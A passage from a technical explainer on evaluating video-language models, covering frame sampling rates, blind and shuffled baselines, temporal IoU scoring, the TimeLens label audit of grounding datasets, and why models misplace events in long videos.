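| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 69 | 34.8% | 54 of 231 | 26.0% |
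| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 291 | 27.8% | 1 of 9 | 27.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1 | 69 | 29.0% | 41 of 231 | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 | 278 | 25.5% | 5 of 22 | 25.3% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 1 | 69 | 30.4% | 45 of 231 | 22.0% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 8 | 278 | 21.2% | 3 of 22 | 20.7% |

At one frame per second, the input contained enough evidence to answer fewer than a quarter of the questions. At eight frames per second, the four open models received enough evidence for 278 to 291 of the 300 questions, but answered only 21% to 32% of those correctly. GPT-5.4 received enough for 253, because its interface accepted at most 50 frames, and answered 36% of those correctly. So the models made most of these errors even though the input contained enough evidence.

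The test somewhat overestimates how often the frames contain enough evidence, because the reviewers knew the answer and so could spot the evidence more easily. The 84.3% human score comes from people watching the videos, not the sampled frames, so it doesn't show how well a person would do with the same input as the models.

For 43 of the questions, the models received every frame in the video, so we know without relying on the reviewers' judgement that sampling dropped nothing. Qwen3.6-27B answered 9 of these questions correctly, Gemma-4-31B answered 13, and InternVL3.5-30B answered 5.

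### Event removal, shuffling and the blind baseline

A model can also answer correctly without seeing the decisive event. To measure how often this happens, Liu and colleagues cut the decisive events out of the input for the 300 audited questions and ran three models again. Accuracy fell from 30.7% to 15.7% for Qwen3.6-27B, from 25.3% to 14.7% for Gemma-4-31B, and from 20.7% to 13.0% for InternVL3.5-30B. The models lost between a third and a half of their correct answers, so those answers probably depended on the event. Some of the remaining correct answers must come from the frames before and after, despite the annotators' efforts to rule that out, and some from guesses.

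The blind baseline shows how far guessing can go. Six models scored between 3.4% and 14.6%:

| Model | With video | Without video | Without video, multiple choice | Without video, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 31.3% | 14.6% | 26.6% | 10.9% |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | 27.8% | 6.9% | 23.2% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 22.5% | 8.0% | 25.3% | 2.6% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 22.1% | 12.7% | 18.1% | 11.0% |
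| Gemma-4-31B | 19.9% | 3.4% | 10.1% | 1.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 16.7% | 6.9% | 22.4% | 2.1% |

Under the strict rule, random guessing would earn credit on a four-option question only 0.4% of the time. Scores of 20% or more therefore mean that the wording often led the models consistently to the right option. MiMo-V2.5, a model from Xiaomi, can get more than half of its score without the video. A difference of a few points between two models on this benchmark may reflect what they can infer from the text as much as what they see.

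Shuffling tests whether the model uses the order of the frames, by giving it the same frames in random order. Across all 1,000 questions, Qwen3.6-27B fell from 27.3% to 19.4%, Gemma-4-31B from 24.4% to 19.2%, and InternVL3.5-30B from 17.8% to 15.4%. Questions about whether something happened were unaffected, as one would expect, since one clear frame can settle them. Counting scores fell most, from 21.4% to 11.0% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 17.2% to 8.1% for Gemma-4-31B.

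These drops are unusually large for a video benchmark. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, audited 115 video benchmarks and ran the full shuffling test on 51. On the median benchmark, models kept 96% of their ordered score, and shuffling did not lower scores on either version of Video-MME. On Moment-Video, the three models kept 71%, 79% and 87%. Order clearly matters to Moment-Video's questions, and the models make some use of it.

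### Finding the event in a longer video

To check whether models had found the decisive events, Liu and colleagues asked three of them to give the start and end times of the events that supported their answers. A prediction counted as a match if its overlap with the true interval was at least half of the total time the two covered. Qwen3.6-27B matched every necessary event in 27 of the 300 questions, Gemma-4-31B in 30 and InternVL3.5-30B in 12. Yet about 97% of the events had at least one frame in the input.

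That is a harsh test for events this short. If an event lasts 0.54 seconds, a prediction of exactly the right length fails when it is off by more than 0.18 seconds, and at eight frames per second the frames are 0.125 seconds apart. The models answered more accurately on questions where they had matched every event. For Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 44% versus 30%, but the 44% is only 12 correct answers out of 27.

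Scores also drop as videos get longer. Seed-2.0-Pro got over 41% right on videos under 20 seconds and 33.7% on those between 20 and 60 seconds. Beyond three minutes, it and Gemini-3.1-Pro each got 4.76%, while Qwen3.5-27B got none right. Only 21 of the 1,000 videos are that long, so 4.76% is one right answer. One out of 21 is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 24%. Even 24% would be well below the models' scores on short clips, so the drop is probably real, but its size is unknown.

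The cause is also unclear. With 128 frames spread over three minutes, Qwen3.5-27B received one frame every 1.4 seconds, so an event of median length had a 38% chance of appearing in any frame. At least for this model, longer videos bring back the sampling problem that the higher frame rate had solved.

Tests that ensure the evidence is available still find that models have trouble searching for it. Seo and Kim (2026), in *Natural-Language Temporal Grounding in Hour-Long Videos is a Search Problem*, gave Qwen3.5-9B 2,048 frames from videos averaging 76 minutes. The frames were about two seconds apart, and the events typically lasted nine seconds. In 85 of 100 sampled failures, the model picked the wrong part of the video. Yu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *LongVidSearch*, had models search for clips in videos averaging 26 minutes. GPT-5 answered 42% of the questions correctly, but accuracy was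 close to perfect when models received the right clips from the start. The clips were provided as written captions, so the test measures search but not visual perception.

### Planted clips and synthetic events

Testers can avoid annotating real events by inserting their own. The simplest version is the planted-frame test that Willison quotes from the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The test is now easy, and *VideoChat-Flash* (2025) describes accuracies above 99% for many models. *AVOC* (2026), which proposes a way to compress long recordings, runs its version at one frame per second with no cap on frames, so sampling can never drop the planted frame. This tests whether a model can find the image, but not whether sampling under an ordinary frame limit would have included it.

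*TimeScope* (2025), a harder version from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, plants clips of 5 to 10 seconds in videos that run from one minute to eight hours. Some questions need only one frame of the clip, while others require the model to put several planted words in order or count how many times a man swings an axe. In the first results, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to stay accurate on videos longer than an hour.

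Song and colleagues later ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 300 TimeScope questions with increasing numbers of uniformly sampled frames. It scored 64% with 32 frames, 78% with 128, 89% with 512 and 91% with 600. Sampling accounts for most of the difficulty on this test, because a model that receives part of the relevant clip can usually answer. On LongTimeScope, a companion test, the same model rose from 28% to 45%, gaining only one point from the first 96 extra frames. Part of that score does not depend on the video. The audit's reference model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored more than nine points lower on LongTimeScope with the video than a model given only the text, so the 28% may reflect little more than guessing.

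Planted clips stand out from their surroundings and last for seconds. *The Low-Frequency Trap* (Baskar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested brief events with 24-second animations of a ball bouncing off walls up to 12 times, at rates from one bounce every two seconds to four per second. A program draws each animation, so the exact time of every bounce is known. Gemini 3.6 Flash counted the bounces correctly in 19.6% of the videos at about one frame per second and in 29.3% at four frames per second. When given only three frames around each bounce, it counted correctly in 68.6%. Its accuracy in this condition was almost perfect up to five bounces, fell to 57% at eight and was near zero at ten or more.

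The 68.6% is an upper limit, because a model could count the groups of frames instead of the bounces. Even so, sampling can't explain the failure at ten or more bounces, so something also goes wrong when the model has to keep track of many events.

The same study shows why sparse sampling still captures some events. In a second set of animations, an object changes state and stays that way until the next change. Gemini counted 37.1% of these correctly, against 6.4% for brief blinks at the same rates. The new state is still visible when the next frame is sampled, by which time a blink has ended.

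### How many errors sampling explains

At one frame per second, about 80% of the errors on the 300 audited Moment-Video questions fell on questions whose frames lacked enough evidence. Raising the rate to eight frames per second gave nearly every question enough evidence, but the models still missed most of the questions they had missed without it. Wrong answers fell from 222 to 218 for Qwen3.5-27B, from 226 to 208 for Qwen3.6-27B, and from 233 to 202 for GPT-5.4, but rose from 234 to 238 for InternVL3.5-30B.

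A better measure is the share of errors that disappears when the model gets more frames. The next table shows this share, calculated from the published scores. The Moment-Video figures cover all 1,000 questions.

| Test | Model | Change in frames | Wrong before | Wrong after | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moment-Video | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 1 to 5 per second | 73.1% | 61.7% | 16% |
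| Moment-Video | GPT-5.4 | 1 to 8 per second | 79.6% | 70.2% | 12% |
| Moment-Video | Qwen3.5-397B | 1 to 16 per second | 77.2% | 72.9% | 6% |
| Moment-Video | Qwen3.5-27B | 1 to 16 per second | 75.9% | 74.3% | 2% |
| Bouncing ball | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1 to 4 per second | 80.4% | 70.7% | 12% |
| TimeScope | Claude Opus 5 | 32 to 600 in all | 36% | 9% | 75% |
| LVBench | Claude Opus 5 | 32 to 600 in all | 43% | 25% | 42% |
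| LongTimeScope | Claude Opus 5 | 32 to 600 in all | 72% | 55% | 24% |
| Video-MME | Claude Opus 5 | 32 to 600 in all | 19% | 15% | 21% |
| HourVideo | Claude Opus 5 | 32 to 600 in all | 75% | 77% | none |

Sparse sampling explains at most about a sixth of the errors on brief events in short videos, and almost none for some models. Switching Seed-2.0-Pro from 64 plain frames to ByteDance's own processing removes 21% of its errors, but that change may involve more than the number of frames. When the model has to find a conspicuous clip of several seconds in a long video, sparse sampling can explain as much as three quarters of the errors. On HourVideo, a benchmark of hour-long recordings, Claude Opus 5 scores only a few points above chance however many frames it receives.

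The shares in the table are net figures, so the true shares may be higher. Extra frames can give a model the evidence for one question and mislead it on another, and the total reflects only the difference. Song and colleagues examined 9,651 errors that models made with video and found that a model given only the text had answered 21% of those questions correctly. Comparing the sparse and dense runs question by question would separate the gains from the losses.

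## Scoring an answer to the question "when?"

Liu and colleagues judged the times that models gave for Moment-Video's events by temporal IoU, short for intersection over union. This standard measure of temporal grounding divides the time that the predicted and true intervals share by the total time that the two cover. (Some of the literature calls the task video moment retrieval or temporal sentence grounding, as Wu and colleagues note, but the scoring is the same.)

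Suppose an event runs from 100 to 110 seconds and a model answers 104 to 116. The intervals share the 6 seconds from 104 to 110 and together cover the 16 seconds from 100 to 116, so the temporal IoU is 6/16, or 0.375. An exact answer scores 1, and an answer that doesn't overlap the event scores 0.

Benchmarks usually report two summaries of these scores. mIoU is the mean over all queries, often multiplied by 100. R1@m is the share of queries for which the model's top answer has a temporal IoU above a threshold m, usually 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The answer in the example counts as correct at 0.3 but not at 0.5. A model with an mIoU of 50 might score an IoU of 0.5 on every query, or get half of the intervals exactly right and miss the rest, and R1@0.7 would distinguish these cases.

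If a prediction has the right length but is s seconds late, the score for an event of d seconds is (d − s)/(d + s). For a 10-second event, the prediction can be late by up to 5.4 seconds at a threshold of 0.3, 3.3 seconds at 0.5 and 1.8 seconds at 0.7. For a 3-second event, it can be late by up to one second at 0.5, which is the gap between frames at a common sampling rate.

### What the measure rewards and ignores

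A model that answers with the whole video includes the event, but its temporal IoU is close to zero when the event is short. The shared time is the length of the event and the total is the length of the video, so a 10-second event in an hour-long recording scores 10/3,600, or about 0.003. The score is higher when the event fills more of the video. If an event takes up 60% of a clip, answering with the whole clip scores 0.6, which counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5.

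Temporal IoU also doesn't measure how far off a miss is. For the event at 100 to 110 seconds, the answers "111 to 121" and "3,000 to 3,010" both score 0, though the first would take a viewer close to the event. *TimeLens2* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a training problem and adds a second score that falls gradually with distance. Benchmarks rarely report such a score, so readers usually can't tell whether a low mIoU comes from near misses or from searching the wrong part of the video.

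The score also depends on how the software reads the answer. *Temporal Weight Surgery* (Asgarov and Thomas, 2026) used the same parser for all the models it tested. The parser reads "12:40" as minutes and seconds and a plain number as seconds, and an answer without a valid interval scores zero. A model that finds an event 12 minutes in but writes "12.0 seconds" therefore also scores zero.

### Three datasets of short videos

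Most published grounding scores come from three datasets. None of them tests long video, since their videos average between 30 seconds and two and a half minutes.

Charades-STA consists of short clips that crowd workers filmed of themselves acting out everyday scripts. The sentences in the scripts had no time labels. According to *Weakly-Supervised Multi-Level Attentional Reconstruction Network for Grounding Textual Queries in Videos* (2020), the dataset's makers used language-processing software to generate a time label for each sentence and then had people check the results.

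ActivityNet Captions was originally a dataset for captioning YouTube videos. Annotators wrote a paragraph about each video and marked when the event in each sentence happened. In the grounding benchmark, each sentence is a separate query, so one such as "Another child walks by the swing set" can lack the context that the rest of the paragraph gave.

QVHighlights covers mixed subjects and has the longest videos of the three, averaging about 150 seconds. Asgarov, Pyati and colleagues (2026), in *CAPTURE*, note that QVHighlights may list several correct intervals for a query, while Charades-STA and ActivityNet Captions list only one. The QVHighlights test labels are not public, so researchers generally use the validation set.

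### The TimeLens audit

In December 2025, *TimeLens* (2025) reported a manual audit of all three datasets. The audit applied six rules:

- The query must be clear and specific. "The game continues" fails.
- The event must actually happen in the video.
- Each query in a video must be unique, so that two near-identical queries don't describe the same event.
- The query must not give away its position. "Ending credits" fails, because a model can name the last few seconds without looking at anything else.
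- The labelled times must be precise and exclude anything that doesn't match the query.
- No other part of the video may match the query.

Queries like "ending credits" are common partly because annotators find them easy to label.

The annotators watched each video in full with the sound off and without seeing the original times. They recorded whether the event happened once, several times or never, or noted that they couldn't tell. Whoever found an error also corrected it, usually by making the query more specific. For example, "a person walking" might become "a man wearing blue clothes is walking" if several people walk through the video. A different annotator then checked every sample, and a batch with too many errors went back for relabelling.

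In Charades-STA, 20.6% of samples broke the uniqueness rule and 34.9% had inaccurate times. Duplicate queries give some events extra weight in the average, though they don't make any single label wrong. Inaccurate times are more serious because they can penalise a correct answer and reward a wrong one.

| Dataset | Original videos | Original queries | Corrected videos | Corrected queries | Queries revised or rewritten |
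|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charades-STA | 1,334 | 3,720 | 1,313 | 3,363 | 2,467 (73%) |
| ActivityNet Captions | 4,885 | 17,031 | 1,455 | 4,500 | 3,137 (70%) |
| QVHighlights | 1,529 | 1,542 | 1,511 | 1,541 | 859 (56%) |

The corrected sets, called TimeLens-Bench, are largely new tests. *TimeLens* changed the query as well as the times in 69% of cases, and chose its ActivityNet sample to balance short and long videos. A model's score can therefore change because the labels are now right, the queries are clearer or the mix of videos is different.

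### How the corrections reordered the models

Charades-STA shows the largest change. The table gives mIoU for the 11 models with scores on both versions. Some of the old scores come from the models' own papers, and the audit team measured the rest.

| Model | Source of old score | Old labels | Corrected set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | audit team | 34.6 | 52.8 |
| TimeLens-7B | audit team | 42.3 | 48.8 |
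| Gemini-2.5-Flash | audit team | 31.1 | 48.6 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | audit team | 35.1 | 46.7 |
| GPT-4o | audit team | 34.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-5 | audit team | 28.4 | 40.5 |
| VideoChat-Flash-7B | own paper | 45.2 | 39.7 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | own paper | 50.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | own paper | 43.6 | 39.3 |
| Time-R1-7B | own paper | 58.1 | 36.6 |
| VideoChat-R1-7B | own paper | 60.8 | 33.7 |

Gemini-2.5-Pro rose from ninth place to first, and VideoChat-R1 fell from first to last. Gemini-2.5-Pro also scored highest on the other two corrected sets, with an mIoU of 58.1 on ActivityNet and 70.4 on QVHighlights. On Charades, the larger TimeLens-8B, the audit team's own model, scored higher, at 55.2.

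The rise of the proprietary models is solid evidence that the old test undervalued them, because the same testers produced both scores. The fall of the open models is harder to measure. Qwen2.5-VL-7B appears to lose 4.3 points of mIoU, but its old figure comes from another team's run. In the audit team's own runs, its R1@0.5 barely changed, from 38.2% on the old labels to 37.8% on the corrected set. VideoChat-R1's 27-point drop is too large to attribute to differences in testing. Its developers trained it on data from a single domain, so it may have learned patterns in that domain's labels.

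Correcting the other two datasets changed the models' ranking less. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and MiMo-VL-7B scored lower on the original ActivityNet Captions than on the corrected version, so the old labels did not inflate every open model's score. The audit team ran all five models on both versions of QVHighlights, and the only change in ranking was that Gemini-2.0-Flash overtook TimeLens-7B.

Even with the corrected scores, the predicted times could be more precise. On Charades, Gemini-2.5-Pro hits 61.1% of queries at a threshold of 0.5 but only 34.0% at 0.7. For a 6-second event, a typical length in that dataset, a prediction just over a second late misses the stricter threshold. The testers gave Gemini one frame per second, so sampling alone could cause some of these misses. For videos over 80 seconds, they had to pack GPT-5's frames four to an image, which may have lowered its scores on the two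 sets with longer videos.

### Models released in 2026

Zhu and colleagues tested open models from 2026 on the corrected sets. The table shows mIoU, with two proprietary models from 2025 for comparison.

| Model | Charades | ActivityNet | QVHighlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeLens2-8B | 58.6 | 58.6 | 70.2 |
| TimeLens2-4B | 57.7 | 59.0 | 69.3 |
| VideoChat3-4B | 56.1 | 54.6 | 67.0 |
| InternVideo3-8B | 53.2 | 46.3 | 59.2 |
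| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 52.6 | 52.4 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 48.2 | 52.6 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 47.5 | 53.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 46.0 | 48.9 | 60.6 |
| Molmo2-4B | 34.7 | 40.9 | 60.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro (2025) | 52.8 | 58.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 40.5 | 42.9 | 56.8 |

Small models trained for grounding now match or beat Gemini-2.5-Pro on these short videos. Size alone helps little, since Qwen3.5-397B scores only 1.5 points more than Qwen3.5-2B on Charades. The table Zhu and colleagues published in July 2026 has no scores on these three sets for any proprietary model newer than GPT-5, so it can't show how the current Gemini, GPT or Claude models would do.

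Small differences in scores between studies also mean little. Zhu and colleagues list TimeLens-8B at 57.0, 56.3 and 66.8, while its developers reported 55.2, 53.2 and 65.5 on the same queries. TimeLens2-8B's half-point lead over Gemini-2.5-Pro on ActivityNet is smaller than any of these gaps.

Some new work still uses the old labels. *Your VLM Already Knows When* (August 2026) reports results on the original Charades-STA, ActivityNet Captions and QVHighlights, so its scores aren't comparable with those in the table, even though the dataset names are nearly the same.

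### Checking the labels

An evaluator who uses a different dataset can audit it by having two people relabel a few hundred random queries without seeing the original times, then compare their answers with each other and with the dataset. If about a third of the labels are wrong, a sample of 200 gives the error rate to within about 7 percentage points.

Otani, Nakashima and colleagues ran a similar check five years before the TimeLens audit, in *Uncovering Hidden Challenges in Query-Based Video Moment Retrieval* (2020). They collected five new answers for each of 1,000 Charades-STA queries and 1,288 ActivityNet queries. A randomly chosen person's answer matched the original label, at a threshold of 0.5, for only 42.8% of the Charades-STA queries and 35.4% of the ActivityNet ones. The best specialised models they tested matched the labels more often than people who had watched the videos, at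 51.7% and 44.8%.

Next, Otani and colleagues replaced the original label with the new answer that best matched the others. The remaining people scored 66.8% and 52.3%, and the best models fell to 34.5% and 36.6%. People's answers matched one another better than they matched the original labels, which suggests that the models had learned something about the labels that wasn't visible in the videos.

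### Guessing from position alone

The models had learned, in part, where events tend to fall in a video. In Charades-STA, events often start at the very beginning and last about a fifth of the video. The wording of the query can narrow this down, since "open" tends to describe an event near the start and "leave" one near the end.

These patterns make a blind baseline easy to build. The evaluator takes the training labels, divides each event's start and length by the length of its video, and finds the most common combination of the two. The baseline predicts that combination for every test query, for example 0 to 6 seconds in a 30-second clip. A stronger version uses the most common combination for the first verb in the query.

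Otani and colleagues found that the verb version beat several published neural networks on Charades-STA. On ActivityNet Captions, a network that received the full sentence but no video came close to the best models. Guessing start and end times at random scored 10.8% on Charades-STA and 13.6% on ActivityNet Captions.

They also cut the test videos into short pieces and shuffled them. On both datasets, 2D-TAN, one of the best models, scored almost the same on the shuffled videos as on the originals, and it gave exactly the same answer for 67.9% of the ActivityNet queries. Its advantage over the verb baseline came mainly from long events, which are easier to hit by predicting a long interval.

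The reverse check withholds the query. *Learning Sample Importance for Cross-Scenario Video Temporal Grounding* (2022) masked every query word in ActivityNet Captions and found that models could still locate labelled moments using regularities in the videos.

The models in these studies were trained and tested on the same datasets. A general-purpose model that has never seen a dataset's labels is less likely to have learned its patterns, but developers now train on large mixtures of grounding data, so the check is still worth running. Removing queries like "ending credits" does not remove the broader tendency of events to start early, so the corrected datasets need their own position-only baseline.

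### Events that happen more than once

If an event happens twice and the label lists only one occurrence, a model that finds the other scores zero. Otani and colleagues show a video of gymnasts practising the same jump repeatedly, where all five annotators marked moments that fit the query to some extent but only one moment counts as correct in the dataset. Scoring against whichever annotator's answer is closest makes the test fairer. TimeLens instead rewrites the query until only one moment fits, so its corrected datasets can't be used to test whether a model finds every occurrence.

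When the labels do list several intervals, the scoring program can still compute temporal IoU by merging the true intervals into one set and the predicted intervals into another, then dividing the time the two sets share by the total time they cover. Suppose an event happens at 100 to 110 seconds and again at 300 to 310. A model that returns only the first interval, with exact times, scores 10/20, or 0.5. A model that returns both but places each one four seconds late scores 12/28, or 0.43. Someone who wants every occurrence would probably prefer the second answer.

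F1 scores compare the intervals one by one, but they depend on the IoU threshold. Each late interval in the example has an IoU of 0.43, so the second model gets a perfect F1 at a threshold of 0.3 and zero at 0.5. The first model gets 0.67 at both. It helps to report F1 at two thresholds along with the share of queries for which the model returned the right number of intervals.

*Grounding with Confidence* (Chen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of this kind on OMTG-Bench, which has 320 queries and 1,173 true intervals, nearly four per query. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned the right number of intervals for 50.9% of queries and had an F1 of 43.6 at a threshold of 0.5. ByteDance's Seed-1.8 returned the right number for only 38.1% of queries but had a higher F1, 54.7. TimeLens-8B, which beat Gemini on the corrected Charades set, never returned the right number. Its standard prompt asks for one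 start time and one end time, so a good score on single events is little evidence of how well it finds repeated ones.

### Events that never happen

People searching a recording often don't know whether the event is in it. The three standard datasets don't test whether a model can tell that an event is missing, because every query is supposed to have a match. Many models return an interval whatever the query.

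*Learning to Refuse* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests models on sets in which half the queries describe events that are not in the video. It extends temporal IoU so that a correct refusal scores 1 and an interval for a missing event scores 0. It also computes F1 separately for queries with and without a matching event. A model that always returns an interval has perfect recall and 50% precision for queries with a match, which gives an F1 of 66.7, and its F1 for the other queries is 0. The average is 33.3, which is what the older model TimeChat scored.

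The difficulty of a query about an event missing from the video depends on how the evaluator creates it. A query borrowed from another video usually describes something completely different from what the video shows. Lee and colleagues also altered details of real queries, for example by asking for a chef cutting steaks in a video of a chef cooking pasta. On ActivityNet videos, Time-R1's average F1 was 83.9 with borrowed queries and 70.5 with altered queries overall, but 60.0 when only one detail differed.

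Chen and colleagues ran the easier test on the corrected sets. They paired each video with a query from another one and told the models they could return an empty list. TimeLens2-4B still returned an interval for 91% of the borrowed queries on Charades, 66% on ActivityNet and 72% on QVHighlights. Some borrowed queries may match by chance, since a person opens a door in many home videos, but hardly often enough to explain these rates. The model is near the top of the mIoU table, but mIoU doesn't count false alarms.

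Rejecting intervals whose confidence score fell below a threshold cut the false alarm rate to between 13% and 21%. These rates are somewhat optimistic because Chen and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data. In a separate test on OMTG-Bench, with a threshold that had given 80% precision on other videos, only 72% of the accepted intervals were correct. An evaluator should therefore set the threshold on one set of videos and measure false alarms on another.

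A system can also use confidence scores to decide how much footage to return when the video contains the event. The method of Asgarov and colleagues returns several likely clips instead of one. It uses labelled examples to work out how much footage it must return to reach a chosen success rate, such as including a clip that matches the event at an IoU of at least 0.5 for 80% of queries. With TimeLens2-8B on QVHighlights, a viewer would have to watch 18% of each video on average, or about 27 seconds, compared with 55% with an earlier method. The success rate is guaranteed only if new videos resemble the labelled examples and every query has a match.

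## Why models give wrong times in long videos and what corrects them

On the corrected short-video sets, the best open models reach an mIoU of about 60. Scores fall by about half on longer recordings. Zhu and colleagues tested many of the same models on four further benchmarks. VUE-TR and VUE-TR-V2 contain long videos and ask for every interval that matches a query. MomentSeeker's queries are questions rather than descriptions of the event. Ego4D-NLQ uses first-person recordings that average about nine minutes. The table gives mIoU, with gaps where they list no score.

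| Model | Mean of the three short sets | VUE-TR | VUE-TR-V2 | MomentSeeker | Ego4D-NLQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 21.9 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | 39.7 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 46.7 | – | 20.0 | – | – |
| TimeLens-8B | 60.0 | 43.6 | 34.0 | 21.9 | 15.7 |
| VideoChat3-4B | 59.2 | 47.9 | 40.2 | 25.9 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 55.7 | 42.2 | 34.5 | 23.3 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.5 | 25.5 | 14.0 | 9.8 | 5.3 |

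Length is not the only difference between these benchmarks, since the longer ones also ask different kinds of question. Seo and Kim separated the two by cropping hour-long videos around the event. The query and the event stayed the same, and only the amount of surrounding footage changed. Qwen3.5-9B received 768 frames at every length:

| Length of the clip | mIoU |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 57.2 |
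| 1 minute | 54.1 |
| 5 minutes | 46.6 |
| 10 minutes | 38.1 |
| 20 minutes | 26.5 |
| 40 minutes | 9.8 |
| 76 minutes (full video, on average) | 5.3 |

In a 76-minute video, the 768 frames are about six seconds apart, so a typical nine-second event still appears in at least one of them. The gaps make the event's start and end hard to place exactly. But errors of a few seconds can't explain an average as low as 5.3, so most of the predictions must be in the wrong part of the video.

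Newer proprietary models have the same trouble. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 46.6 on the original Charades-STA and 11.5 on Seo and Kim's full-length videos. With 64 frames, GPT-5.4 scored 29.9 and 1.3 on the same two tests. With 512 frames, it scored 4.2 on the long videos, but half of its answers contained no readable time interval.

Progress on short videos is also hard to see. *RVG-Bench* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 52.7 on the corrected Charades set with sound and 48.2 without, while the TimeLens team had measured Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52.8 without sound. The two teams used different prompts, so the lower score doesn't show that the newer model is worse. *OmniGround* (2026) lists scores of 44.1 to 47.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on five other grounding benchmarks.

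### Telling the model when each frame occurs

The vision encoder doesn't tell the language model when each frame occurs. Wu and colleagues note that standard encoders treat a video as an unordered bag of features. Developers add the missing information in three main ways:

- Position embeddings are numeric signals that tell the language model where each token sits in the sequence. Qwen2.5-VL's version has separate components for time, height and width. The model must learn how these signals correspond to seconds.
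- Drawn timestamps appear in the picture itself, like the clock on security footage, and the model has to read them.
- Written timestamps, which Molmo2 uses, are ordinary text, such as "10.2 seconds", placed before the tokens of each frame.

*TimeLens* compares these options on the corrected sets, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model. The scores are mIoU after training:

| How the input gives the time | Charades | ActivityNet | QVHighlights |
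|---|---|---|---|
| Position embeddings | 36.6 | 33.1 | 49.2 |
| Frame number drawn on each frame | 44.0 | 33.3 | 42.3 |
| Time drawn on each frame | 46.3 | 39.8 | 53.6 |
| All times listed once, before the video | 45.8 | 35.2 | 42.8 |
| Frame number written before each frame | 45.6 | 36.9 | 47.2 |
| Time written before each frame | 48.3 | 43.1 | 56.7 |

The first row is not a fair control. All twelve of its published figures match, to the decimal, those the same paper lists for Time-R1-7B, another team's model. The described set-up implies a new training run with position embeddings, which would not reproduce another model's results exactly. The row is probably Time-R1 itself, which had noisier training data and learned to write out its reasoning before answering.

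The difference in data could explain the whole gap. When trained on the original noisy labels with written timestamps, the TimeLens model scored 35.6, 31.3 and 44.6, all below the position-embedding row. The 11.7-point gap between 36.6 and 48.3 on Charades is therefore very weak evidence against position embeddings.

The other five rows don't have this problem, and they support more modest conclusions. Giving the model each frame's time works better than giving it the frame number, by 2.7 points on Charades and by 6.2 and 9.5 on the two sets with longer videos. Putting each time next to its frame works better than listing all the times at the start, by 2.5 points on Charades and by 7.9 and 13.9 on the longer sets. Written timestamps beat drawn ones by only two or three points, although the written version used one frame per second and the drawn version two.

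Written timestamps also stay correct when a system compresses video by merging or discarding tokens, however it numbers the tokens that remain. *VidToC* (2026) describes two ways of handling position numbers. Software can keep the original numbers, which leaves gaps where tokens disappeared, or renumber the remaining tokens from the start. Renumbering closes the gaps, so two frames a minute apart can appear adjacent.

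Timestamps drawn on the frames need no change to the model, but they can hide part of the scene or blend into the background. *Long-to-Short Video Evidence Reasoning for Grounded Question Answering* (2026) proposes choosing the corner and font colour for each frame to avoid this. *VTimeCoT* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adds a progress bar below each frame that shows the time in seconds. With no training, mIoU on the original Charades-STA rose from 24.3 to 43.4 for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 40.2 to 46.8 for GPT-4o. Some of this gain came from a separate retrieval model, which highlighted likely segments on the bar.

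The answer format also affects accuracy. Some models give times as a percentage of the video or as a position on a fixed scale. *TiTok* (2026) points out that each unit then covers more time in a longer video. One percent is 0.3 seconds of a 30-second clip but 36 seconds of an hour-long video. A nine-second event inside a 36-second interval has a temporal IoU of at most 0.25, so a model that answers in whole percentages fails at a threshold of 0.3 even when it finds the event.

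Plain numbers in seconds avoid this limit. *How Should Video LLMs Output Time?* (2026) reports that Chrono, an earlier system, achieved competitive grounding with ordinary text output when its input included timestamps and the video's length.

### Searching among similar moments

In the cropping test, the number of other moments that could be mistaken for the right one changes while the time encoding stays the same, so the encoding does not explain the fall from 57.2 to 5.3.

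Seo and Kim also lengthened 30-second Charades clips by padding them with unrelated footage. Qwen3.5-9B's score fell from 57.2 to 24.7 when the padded video lasted 10 minutes, and to 18.3 at 20 minutes. Among the 200 worst failures, the model chose a moment in the padding 47% of the time at 10 minutes and 74.5% at 20.

Many of these apparent failures may be reasonable answers. A query such as "a person walks through the doorway" can describe the padding just as accurately as the original clip. Seo and Kim therefore built their main benchmark from naturally long videos and filtered out repeated events. Language models did most of the filtering, checking for duplicate descriptions and then examining frames near the labelled events. This process could have missed a second match far from the label, so the share of failures attributed to search, 85 of 100, is probably somewhat too high.

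On full-length videos, a much simpler method finds the right region more reliably. CLIP, a model from 2021, scores how well a picture matches a sentence. Seo and Kim applied it to one frame per second and returned the best-matching stretch. This method scored 26.9, compared with 11.0 for Qwen3.5-9B with 2,048 frames and 11.5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. On short clips, Qwen did better than CLIP, scoring 57.9 to 33.2.

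Combining CLIP and Qwen works better still. When CLIP picked its three best moments, the software kept a minute on either side of each, and Qwen searched only those six minutes, the mIoU rose to 35.4. Keeping ten moments lowered it to 29.5, because Qwen again had to search 20 minutes of footage, and keeping a single five-minute window gave 30.2. Seo and Kim describe the 35.4 as a 6.7-fold improvement over Qwen with the same 768 frames, but it is about three times Qwen's best score on the full videos.

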